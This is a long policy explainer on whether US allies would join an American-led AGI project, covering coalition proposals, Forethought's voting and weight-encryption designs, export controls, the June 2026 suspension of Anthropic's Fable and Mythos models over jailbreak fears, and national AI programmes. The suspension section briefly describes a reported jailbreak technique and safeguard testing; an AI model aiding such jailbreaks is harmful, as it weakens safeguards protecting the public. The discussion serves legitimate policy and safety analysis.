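# Would US allies join an American-led AGI project or build their own AI?

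## What would allies give and get in a US-led AGI project?

A US-led AGI project would be a joint effort by the United States and other governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. No such project exists. Since 2023, several researchers have drawn up plans for international AGI projects, and the heads of two leading American AI companies have called for a looser coalition in which democracies stay ahead under American leadership.

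A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. A *middle power* is an economically or technically strong country other than the United States and China. *Sovereign AI* is a country's control over some or all of the compute, data and models it depends on, though people disagree about how much control it requires. In *The Great AI Game*, the Austrian institute oiip calls for autonomous control over every layer of the AI value chain. No US ally has that, because one or two firms dominate several layers.

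An ally weighing an offer would want to know who else is joining, what each member contributes, what access to the finished models it would get in return, and whether it would have a vote. Proposals for a US-led project cover membership and contributions in much more detail than voting.

### Aschenbrenner's two rings

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no government will leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to a start-up. He calls this a forecast more than a recommendation. He says the project need not mean nationalisation and compares it instead to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He pictures the labs merging more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriating trillions of dollars,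 and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner proposes two rings of allies. The inner ring would develop superintelligence together, an arrangement he compares to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic work. He chooses its members for what they would contribute: Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democracies for their industry. He adds that allies would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence, but he doesn't explain how they would do so or specify vote shares. He wants the giant computing clusters to be in the United States.

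His model for the outer ring is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, together with the later non-proliferation treaty. A broader group of countries, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and receive a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on applications with military uses.

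*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a detailed scorecard on a personal blog, finds that his technical forecasts have done well and his political ones badly. By 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. He expected Washington to tighten export controls, but it had loosened them. The Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting chip exports in May 2025, and in December the president announced that Nvidia could sell fairly advanced chips to China. The closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project was the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 executive order that borrowed the Manhattan Project's language and directed the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI-assisted science.

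His deadline runs to 2028, so his prediction of a government project may still come true. His prediction of a coalition is the part that matters to allies, and events up to May had made it less likely.

### What happened to Britain

The Quebec Agreement is an odd precedent to offer an ally, because it went badly for the junior partner.

Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement in secret on 19 August 1943 to join Britain's bomb project, Tube Alloys, to the much larger American one (International Churchill Society, 2023). Aschenbrenner correctly describes its main terms, which were that neither country would use the weapon against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He leaves out a clause in which Britain accepted whatever post-war industrial benefits the American president considered fair.

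In February 1945 Churchill told Roosevelt that Britain meant to build its own bomb after the war. Roosevelt did not object, according to the Hillsdale College Churchill Project's *Atomic Special Relationship*, but he died two months later. In 1946 Congress, which had not seen the Quebec Agreement, passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain. In 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent over American use of the bomb. It tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the two governments signed an agreement restoring cooperation.

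How much Britain contributed to the Manhattan Project is still disputed. The historical study *Crucial?* quotes one verdict that Britain's technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil", which few of the British scientists at Los Alamos would have accepted. But even if the contribution was large, Britain handed over its knowledge early in return for a promise from one man.

Britain's own nuclear programme was probably only part of the reason it regained US cooperation in 1958. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also made Washington more interested in allied science. Still, Britain had something to offer because it had kept its programme going. An ally that had agreed never to run its own programme could not regain access in the same way.

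### The company heads' coalition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that backed its strategy (the carrot). Eventually, even adversaries would be better off accepting the deal. Amodei also compares his proposal to Atoms for Peace. He writes of "powerful AI" rather than AGI, meaning systems more capable than a Nobel laureate across most fields.

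Amodei's proposal doesn't require a joint laboratory. American companies could build the models, allies would help with the supply chain and the blockade, and the benefits would spread to other countries on terms he doesn't specify. He gives allies no votes. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defends supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies, but argues that democracies should not use it for mass surveillance of their own citizens or for mass propaganda, and should be very cautious with fully autonomous weapons. Each government would have to impose these limits on itself, and allies would have no way to enforce them in Washington.

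Critics of the entente start from that gap. In *Pax Silica*, a polemic on a left-wing British site, Howell (2026) treats the entente as the sketch for Washington's later supply-chain coalition and asks who decides which nations count as hostile. Howell suspects the label could extend beyond Iran and China to South Africa or Spain. Amodei does not answer Howell's question in his essay.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar appeal in *The Washington Post* in July 2024. He called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries built on better security, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. He was franker than Amodei about access, writing that some chips, data and code might be too sensitive to leave the United States, while open-source models would help draw other countries in. Company heads pitched a coalition at the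 G7 summit in 2026.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within days in *The Hopium Wars*. He objected that an entente assumes somebody can control AGI, which nobody yet knows how to do. He argued that if the West races to build it, China will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He called this a suicide race because, unlike in an arms race, everyone loses if anyone builds AGI they can't control. He would prefer that the United States and China each impose safety standards at home, out of self-interest, which would hold back uncontrollable AGI while still allowing narrower, controllable tools.

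Aschenbrenner had already made the best case for the entente in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his essay. He argues that a treaty to slow down would not hold, because cheating is easy and a lead of a few months might be decisive. A coalition two years ahead could stop for six months midway to work on safety and keep its lead, but one with a two-month lead could not. The two men disagree over whether racing creates time for safety work or uses it up, and over whether the leader would stop. Neither question has been tested. The dispute matters to allies because they would be putting money and chips into the race while someone else decided whether to pause it.

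### Plans for a shared project

Two designs from 2023 are more international than anything above. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits equitably. The paper sets aside whether states would agree to this. Lewis Ho and colleagues sketched a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership like the vaccine alliance Gavi, which would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to societies that lack it. Neither design puts the US in charge, which may be why later authors who wanted an agreement a US president could sign started from other models.

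Why would an American president include allies in an AGI project when it would be simpler to proceed without them? *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Belfield (2024), of Cambridge University, gives the fullest answer in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. Its members would include European allies, the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Allies can share the cost of computing clusters, which may reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also have things America lacks. The Dutch company ASML makes the indispensable chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes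 the chips, Britain and Canada have researchers, and France, Canada and Scandinavia have electric power. Europe has little computing power to contribute, however. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana.

Belfield models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries paid in at different tiers and got technology, subcontracts and delivery priority according to their tier. Allied users might use the finished AI through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country might hold copies under monitoring. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

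Belfield argues that deciding by consensus or majority vote risks gridlock or an outvoted United States, so Washington would probably notify and consult its partners, then decide itself. Allies could still complain or leave. The right to leave would matter at the start, when the project needs their money and machines, but much less once the cluster is running. Belfield rates an allied project above a purely private or purely national one on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below both on feasibility.

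### Intelsat for AGI

The research organisation Forethought has done the most to quantify allied influence. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network, whose history it recounts in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone in 1964. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms available. They still got a say because Washington wanted a joint success to show off against the Soviet Union.

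Under Intelsat's original terms, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. The network reached global coverage in 1969, and a renegotiation that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. This is decent evidence that a dominant America will sometimes share control. However, armed forces built separate satellite systems and left Intelsat to commerce, and nobody expects military and commercial uses of AGI to be split so neatly.

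Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model. It defines AGI as systems that do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which is a higher bar than most definitions set. The nine proposed founders are the Five Eyes and four countries that matter to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan matters more to chipmaking than any of them, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

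Members would invest in the project, receive profits in proportion to their investment, and gain the right to buy frontier chips. They would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, a limit the project could change. Countries that stayed outside but accepted the same limit would be "in good standing" and would get cheap, restricted use of the models and a share of the equity. All other countries would lose AI-related trade. A government that signed up could therefore keep its smaller national models but would need permission to build a frontier one.

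Voting power is proportional to equity. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing get 10%, and later buyers get the remaining 23%. The United States can therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include the choice of AI company, the limits on the model's values, deployment, and any release of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model).

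Companies may buy equity but may not vote, so each share a company buys drops out of the count. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing vote. Working the cases through gives this:

| Who buys the last 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
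| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | none |

In the first case, the United States would need nearly all the other founders' votes, or help from later buyers. In the last two, it would need neither. Forethought reserves seats on the governing board for countries with more than 1% of the investment, and a country in good standing has invested nothing, so the answer seems more likely to be "no". If so, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes on its own if companies bought only 12 of the 23 points. And because the shares go on sale in stages, it would have its two-thirds on the first day unless unsold shares somehow carry votes.

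That leaves the founders' condition as the only restraint. It's fairly strong, since any four founders could block a major decision, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it. Under the draft, major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two-thirds of the vote share. An American government with 52 of 77 votes could therefore rewrite the rules alone.

This may be a drafting error in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes itself as work in progress on a line of research that Forethought does not plan to pursue. An allied negotiator would still want to correct it, and could propose Intelsat's rule instead. That rule required American votes plus a fixed number from others, so no change in the American share could make allied consent unnecessary.

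The timing is harder to fix. US allies in Intelsat gained most of their influence when the interim deal expired, and the draft treaty also promises permanent terms, by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes sooner. If Aschenbrenner is even roughly right about the value of a lead of months, five years after AGI is far too late for allies to start bargaining.

### Guarding against the leader

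Votes would protect allies only if the United States were willing to accept losing one. Forethought takes seriously the chance that the United States would build AGI with allied help and then seize the data centres, and it proposes two physical safeguards against this.

One safeguard for allies would be a shared kill switch. Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut the data centres down.

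The other is to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum version of the same proposal, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. For a threshold of six out of nine, the project would hide the key as the value at zero of a curve whose formula has six unknown coefficients, and give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six points are enough to work out the curve and find the key. With only five, every possible key still fits some curve through the points, so five founders acting together would learn nothing about the key.

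The mathematics is sound, but it protects a model only in storage. To use the model, someone has to unlock the weights inside a working data centre, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. Belfield describes a complementary idea, which is to use chips that will not start a training run until every party has approved it cryptographically. These chips would need hardware features that engineers have yet to develop.

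A simpler problem with a kill switch is that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept it, as the forum version concedes in a footnote. Its fallback is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own share. An ally with chips on its own soil could do this without anyone's permission. But if ownership followed territory, the eight allies together could destroy only half the compute, and the other half would still be running in the United States.

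## What has Washington offered its allies, and can they rely on it?

Washington has not yet offered its allies anything like these plans. Since January 2025 it has mostly offered them the right to buy American chips and models, and it has changed the terms several times, once overnight.

### Chips by tier

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule let eighteen allies and partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country was capped by default at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington,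 and individual companies could qualify for more.

A defence treaty did not guarantee a place in the top tier. Poland and the Baltic states belong to NATO, but they faced the same default cap as India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In all, the cap applied to 17 of the 27 EU members. Even top-tier allies were not treated as equals of the United States, because American cloud companies using the rule's general authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power there. The rule treated these allies more favourably on models. It restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but companies headquartered in top-tier countries could receive them without a licence.

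In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. One of the Commerce Department's objections was that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Washington has since negotiated large chip sales mostly country by country, which favors governments that have something to offer in return. The top tier was the closest thing to a published list of allies that the United States trusted with frontier AI, and nothing has replaced it.

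### The American package

OpenAI made its own offer the same month, saying it was coordinating with the US government. Under OpenAI for Countries, the company would help a government build data centres in its country, supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and public services, and contribute to a national fund for start-ups. In return, the country would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The announcement included no vote for partners on what OpenAI builds next.

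Washington took up much the same idea in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* proposed exporting chips, models, software, applications and standards as one package to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. An executive order issued the same day required the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages, name the countries they want to sell to, and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. Federal agencies can then choose packages to support with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

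Allies in this programme can buy chips and models, perhaps on subsidised credit, but they get no early testing and no say over development. The plan also urged allies to match American export controls and not to sell adversaries what American firms were barred from selling. If allies refused, it suggested using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. That threat probably matters more to the Netherlands and Japan, which sell chipmaking equipment, than any loan does.

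### Pax Silica

The State Department's supply-chain group, Pax Silica, comes closest to a standing alliance on AI. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, the founding declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* lists the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, India, Qatar and the UAE among the newer members. Taiwan has endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement.

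Pax Silica's members have promised each other very little. The founding declaration, as posted by the Government of Lithuania, is worded in terms of "we believe", "we seek" and "we support". Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, considers the group the best available way to pursue American technology policy abroad, but reports complaints that it is non-binding, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada. He found few tangible results after the June summit. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

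On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department release, quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists the United States and nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called for stronger enforcement of national rules protecting them, and proposed five working groups. The declaration concerns "Super Intelligence", which is now the administration's name for all AI, and does not propose building superintelligence together. It mentions mutually beneficial access to new technologies but does not specify who would get which models.

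Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, although ASML and TSMC are the two suppliers that an AI supply chain can least do without.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argues for the group in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). He says that a country that builds on American chips, clouds and models ties itself to the other participants for decades, because switching would be so expensive. He is probably right about the expense, but the customer bears most of it. That makes it hard for an ally to leave but does little to stop Washington from withholding a model. Fedasiuk also warns that treating partners as vassals would produce a backlash.

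### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The company sold Fable to the general public with safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, to selected organisations. Before June, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, including those for health care, power and water.

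On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can count giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

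The administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It said that applying the standard behind the directive to everyone would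 essentially halt new frontier models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and without the government's evidence outsiders can't judge who was right.

The administration restored access for Americans first, allowing more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again in late June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July. The company had agreed to work more closely with Washington, including by giving federal authorities future frontier models to test before release.

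In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that exporting the models or transferring them within a foreign country would no longer require a licence. The controls had therefore covered transfers within foreign countries, and would probably have applied to a copy of Mythos in an ally's own data centre. This is awkward for schemes such as OpenAI for Countries, because a government can host an American model without controlling it.

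OpenAI faced restrictions while Anthropic was still negotiating. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. About 20 companies got a preview on 26 June. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners". A Commerce Department centre tested the model, and the White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

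On 25 June, the State Department announced that 35 countries had signed its statement on AI opportunity, but foreigners still could not use Fable or Mythos. When The National asked about the restrictions, a department representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

### Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the cut-off. According to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, several delegations used the opening dinner to discuss wider access with American representatives, mainly Lutnick. The idea was to let select "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions. One diplomat said that the partners might be countries or companies. The difference matters a lot to an ally, because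 a French bank with access to Mythos can repair its own software, but the bank's access does not give the French state a right to the model.

On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. President Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", as Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch. He asked governments to cooperate on security and said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

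Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Sources told CNBC, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, that Amodei wanted it to cover structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips and components that excluded China. This was close to the entente he had proposed in 2024. He made the call for American leadership five days after the US government had forced his company's best models offline. Altman proposed an international forum, less tied to one country, that would set testing standards and give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks.

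Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to two anonymous sources. His office did not immediately comment. His reported agreement is the best evidence that an ally might accept American leadership in principle, but it is weak, because he was talking about a coalition on rules and standards and nobody had told him what Canada would have to give up. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said at the same lunch that the G7 should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable.

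The lunch produced no binding commitments. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that summit participants did agree on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models.

Macron expected progress on access within weeks. In mid-July Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme as only a reported initiative, and no public agreement with foreign governments appears to have followed. Some allied organisations did gain or regain access, but through the companies' own programmes, which Washington took control of. Citing CNBC, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most capable cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources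 disputed this. The framework for this arrangement had still not been published in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Britain's early look

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new American models before release, an arrangement most allies lack. The testing gives the government early warning of what the models can do and some chance to get problems fixed. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from the institute until American testing was over.

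On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed this and would again let American developers give Britain early access to their models. Reuters, in a story published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), got no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, so a single newspaper is the only source for the reversal. If the report is right, Britain has regained early access, but the arrangement is as informal as before.

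### How far can an ally count on access?

All three episodes can be seen as domestic security decisions that officials quickly corrected. Americans lost Fable too, and most American companies had to wait for GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department used export law, which works by nationality, and there was no statutory process of the kind Anthropic wanted. The Anthropic controls lasted less than three weeks, and the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two. On this account, Washington was improvising, not trying to punish its allies, and it would have less need to improvise once it had a settled procedure for testing models.

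But Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said at the time that the episode showed Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models.

Both accounts can be true, because the first concerns Washington's motives and Meyers was talking about its power. An ally planning for the next ten years has to care more about the power. In June, no allied government had a right to notice, an explanation or an appeal. The order made no exception for allies, although the Diffusion Rule had included one for model weights seventeen months earlier. The administration that had imposed the restriction made every correction at its own discretion.

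Cutting allies off hurts Washington too, as Macron pointed out, and American companies will lobby hard against doing it for long, so a lengthy ban on ordinary models is unlikely. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout June. An ally can therefore probably count on American models that are somewhat behind the frontier. It should be much less confident about getting the newest ones, because the security argument for withholding a model gets stronger as the model gets more capable, and would be strongest for AGI.

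### No offer of a shared project

| Offer | Chips | Model access | Early testing | Share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Nearly unlimited for 18 allies, capped for most others | Weights for companies from the 18 | No | No |
| OpenAI for Countries, May 2025 | In data centres on the partner's soil | Yes, as a service | No | No |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | For sale | For sale | No | No |
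| Pax Silica, December 2025 | No guaranteed supply | No guarantee | No | Proposed working groups, mainly on supply chains and security |
| "Trusted partners", June 2026 (reported talks) | No | Under discussion | No | No |
| British testing, reportedly restored October 2026 | No | For testing only | Yes | No |

No official American offer of a jointly governed AGI project is publicly known. The Pax Silica working groups could in time give members some influence over security rules, and the evaluation standards the G7 endorsed could give them a common basis for judging models. Neither would give an ally a vote on whether to train, release or shut down a model. Amodei and Hassabis came closer to making a general offer at Evian, but they run companies and could not commit the US government.

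## How do Britain, Asian partners and the Gulf states combine American and national AI?

All seven governments in this section buy American chips or models while paying for some AI of their own. South Korea is trying hardest to build a strong national model. Britain has mostly stayed close to the American labs, the Gulf states host American data centres, and Singapore adapts free models from other countries.

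### Nvidia's case for national AI

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, made the best-known argument for sovereign AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. He said every country should own the production of its own intelligence. He argued that a nation's data hold its language, history and common sense, and that the nation should turn those data into AI itself rather than let foreigners do it.

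Huang has a commercial interest in saying that, because Nvidia probably sells more chips if forty governments each train a model than if they all subscribe to ChatGPT.

But when the London think tank Chatham House reviewed national AI strategies, it found that governments had their own motives, ranging from defence and economic growth to public services and local languages. It also found growing worry about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad, including in data centres they run in London or Seoul.

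Critics of Huang's argument usually say that training a national model on American chips only shifts a country's dependence from American models to the chips. They can point to Chatham House, which finds that most countries rely almost entirely on American cloud providers and that middle powers are unlikely to develop national models without outside help.

A country that depends on American models can be cut off much faster than one that depends only on American chips. In June, foreign users lost access to Fable and Mythos as soon as Anthropic complied with Washington's order. A chip already installed in a national data centre would have kept working, and so would a model whose weights the government held. Losing the supply of new chips would hurt more slowly, over years, as everyone else upgraded. A national model therefore gives a country useful time to adapt, even if it doesn't make the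 country independent.

### Britain and Japan

Britain has concluded that it can't do everything in AI itself. Its AI action plan sorts compute into three tiers: publicly owned or allocated, privately owned but located in Britain, and located abroad with foreign partners. Chatham House considers a fully home-grown British system unrealistic for economic and practical reasons.

Lack of money is a large part of Britain's problem. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024 and $4.5 billion into British AI, according to Chatham House. Britain produced DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI labs, but Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. In 2025 the government announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to help British AI companies and researchers grow. The country's flagship public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with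 5,448 Nvidia chips.

Britain relies on American companies for the most capable AI models. In 2025 the government signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover, among other things, the use of their models in public services. That September, OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced plans for Stargate UK, a data centre project. Neither the agreements nor the project gives Britain ownership of a frontier model.

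This fits poorly with Britain's stated motive, which is partly military. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence. Britain's best protection is probably its skill at testing models, which gives the American labs and Washington a reason to keep working with it. But the dispute over early access in the autumn showed that Washington can interrupt that testing too.

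Japan combines American and national AI mainly for economic reasons. Its working population is falling sharply, and Chatham House describes a strategy built on productivity, robotics and the protection of Japanese data, with Nvidia as a partner. Since 2024 the economy ministry has run GENIAC, a programme that helps Japanese developers pay for the computing power to train models. It supports many developers, which suits Japan because the country wants AI in its factories and offices more than it wants a single national champion.

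Japan's largest investment in frontier AI comes from a private company and is in an American project. SoftBank, the Tokyo investment group, founded the Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025 with OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. SoftBank took financial responsibility for Stargate, and its founder, Masayoshi Son, became the venture's chairman. Stargate's backers spoke of investing $500 billion in the United States.

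In a sense, investors in allied countries are already paying for an American attempt at AGI. But while SoftBank's investment gives its shareholders a commercial interest in OpenAI, it gives the Japanese government no say over what OpenAI trains or who may use it.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has the most ambitious programme of the seven. In June 2025 it announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI. Chatham House reports that the lead strategist spoke of escaping the "neo-imperialism" of the race between the United States and China, and wanted "full-stack" sovereignty, so that no critical part of the system would depend on a foreign company or government.

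The same month, the government launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that other developers can adapt. It aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry would lend chips to several teams, test their models every few months and drop the weakest.

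The ministry eliminated two of the five original teams, those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026, then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacancy. It eliminated Motif in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

Motif's elimination caused an argument because it had the best model by the usual international measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported that Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry itself said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and was the best from outside the United States and China.

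The scoring reported by Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* shows how the best model could lose. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The best and worst teams finished only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessments and 5 on user evaluations, so Motif could lose any benchmark advantage it had on user evaluations alone. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. Motif objected, but by October the ministry was proceeding with the other three teams.

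The ministry has a reasonable defence. If the goal is to get Korean companies and public offices to use Korean AI, a model that people like using may be worth more than one that does better on tests. But reaching 95% of the frontier is a different goal, and the scoring rules suggest that the government had not chosen between the two.

South Korea has acted more decisively to create customers for its national models. A new service called "AI for Everyone" will offer the public free chatbots and agents. 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표*, reports that no more than 20% of the models in each operator's service may be foreign, and at least half must be Korean models that meet the national contest's standards. Without such a rule, many Koreans would presumably keep using ChatGPT. The science ministry set aside 250 billion won for the service in its proposed 2027 budget, enough to rent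 about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips and serve 10 million people a day, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*.

### South Korea tries again, at ten times the scale

By autumn the government had decided the contest was too small. It kept the contest but moved its focus to industry-specific models, and proposed a separate frontier project costing 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion).

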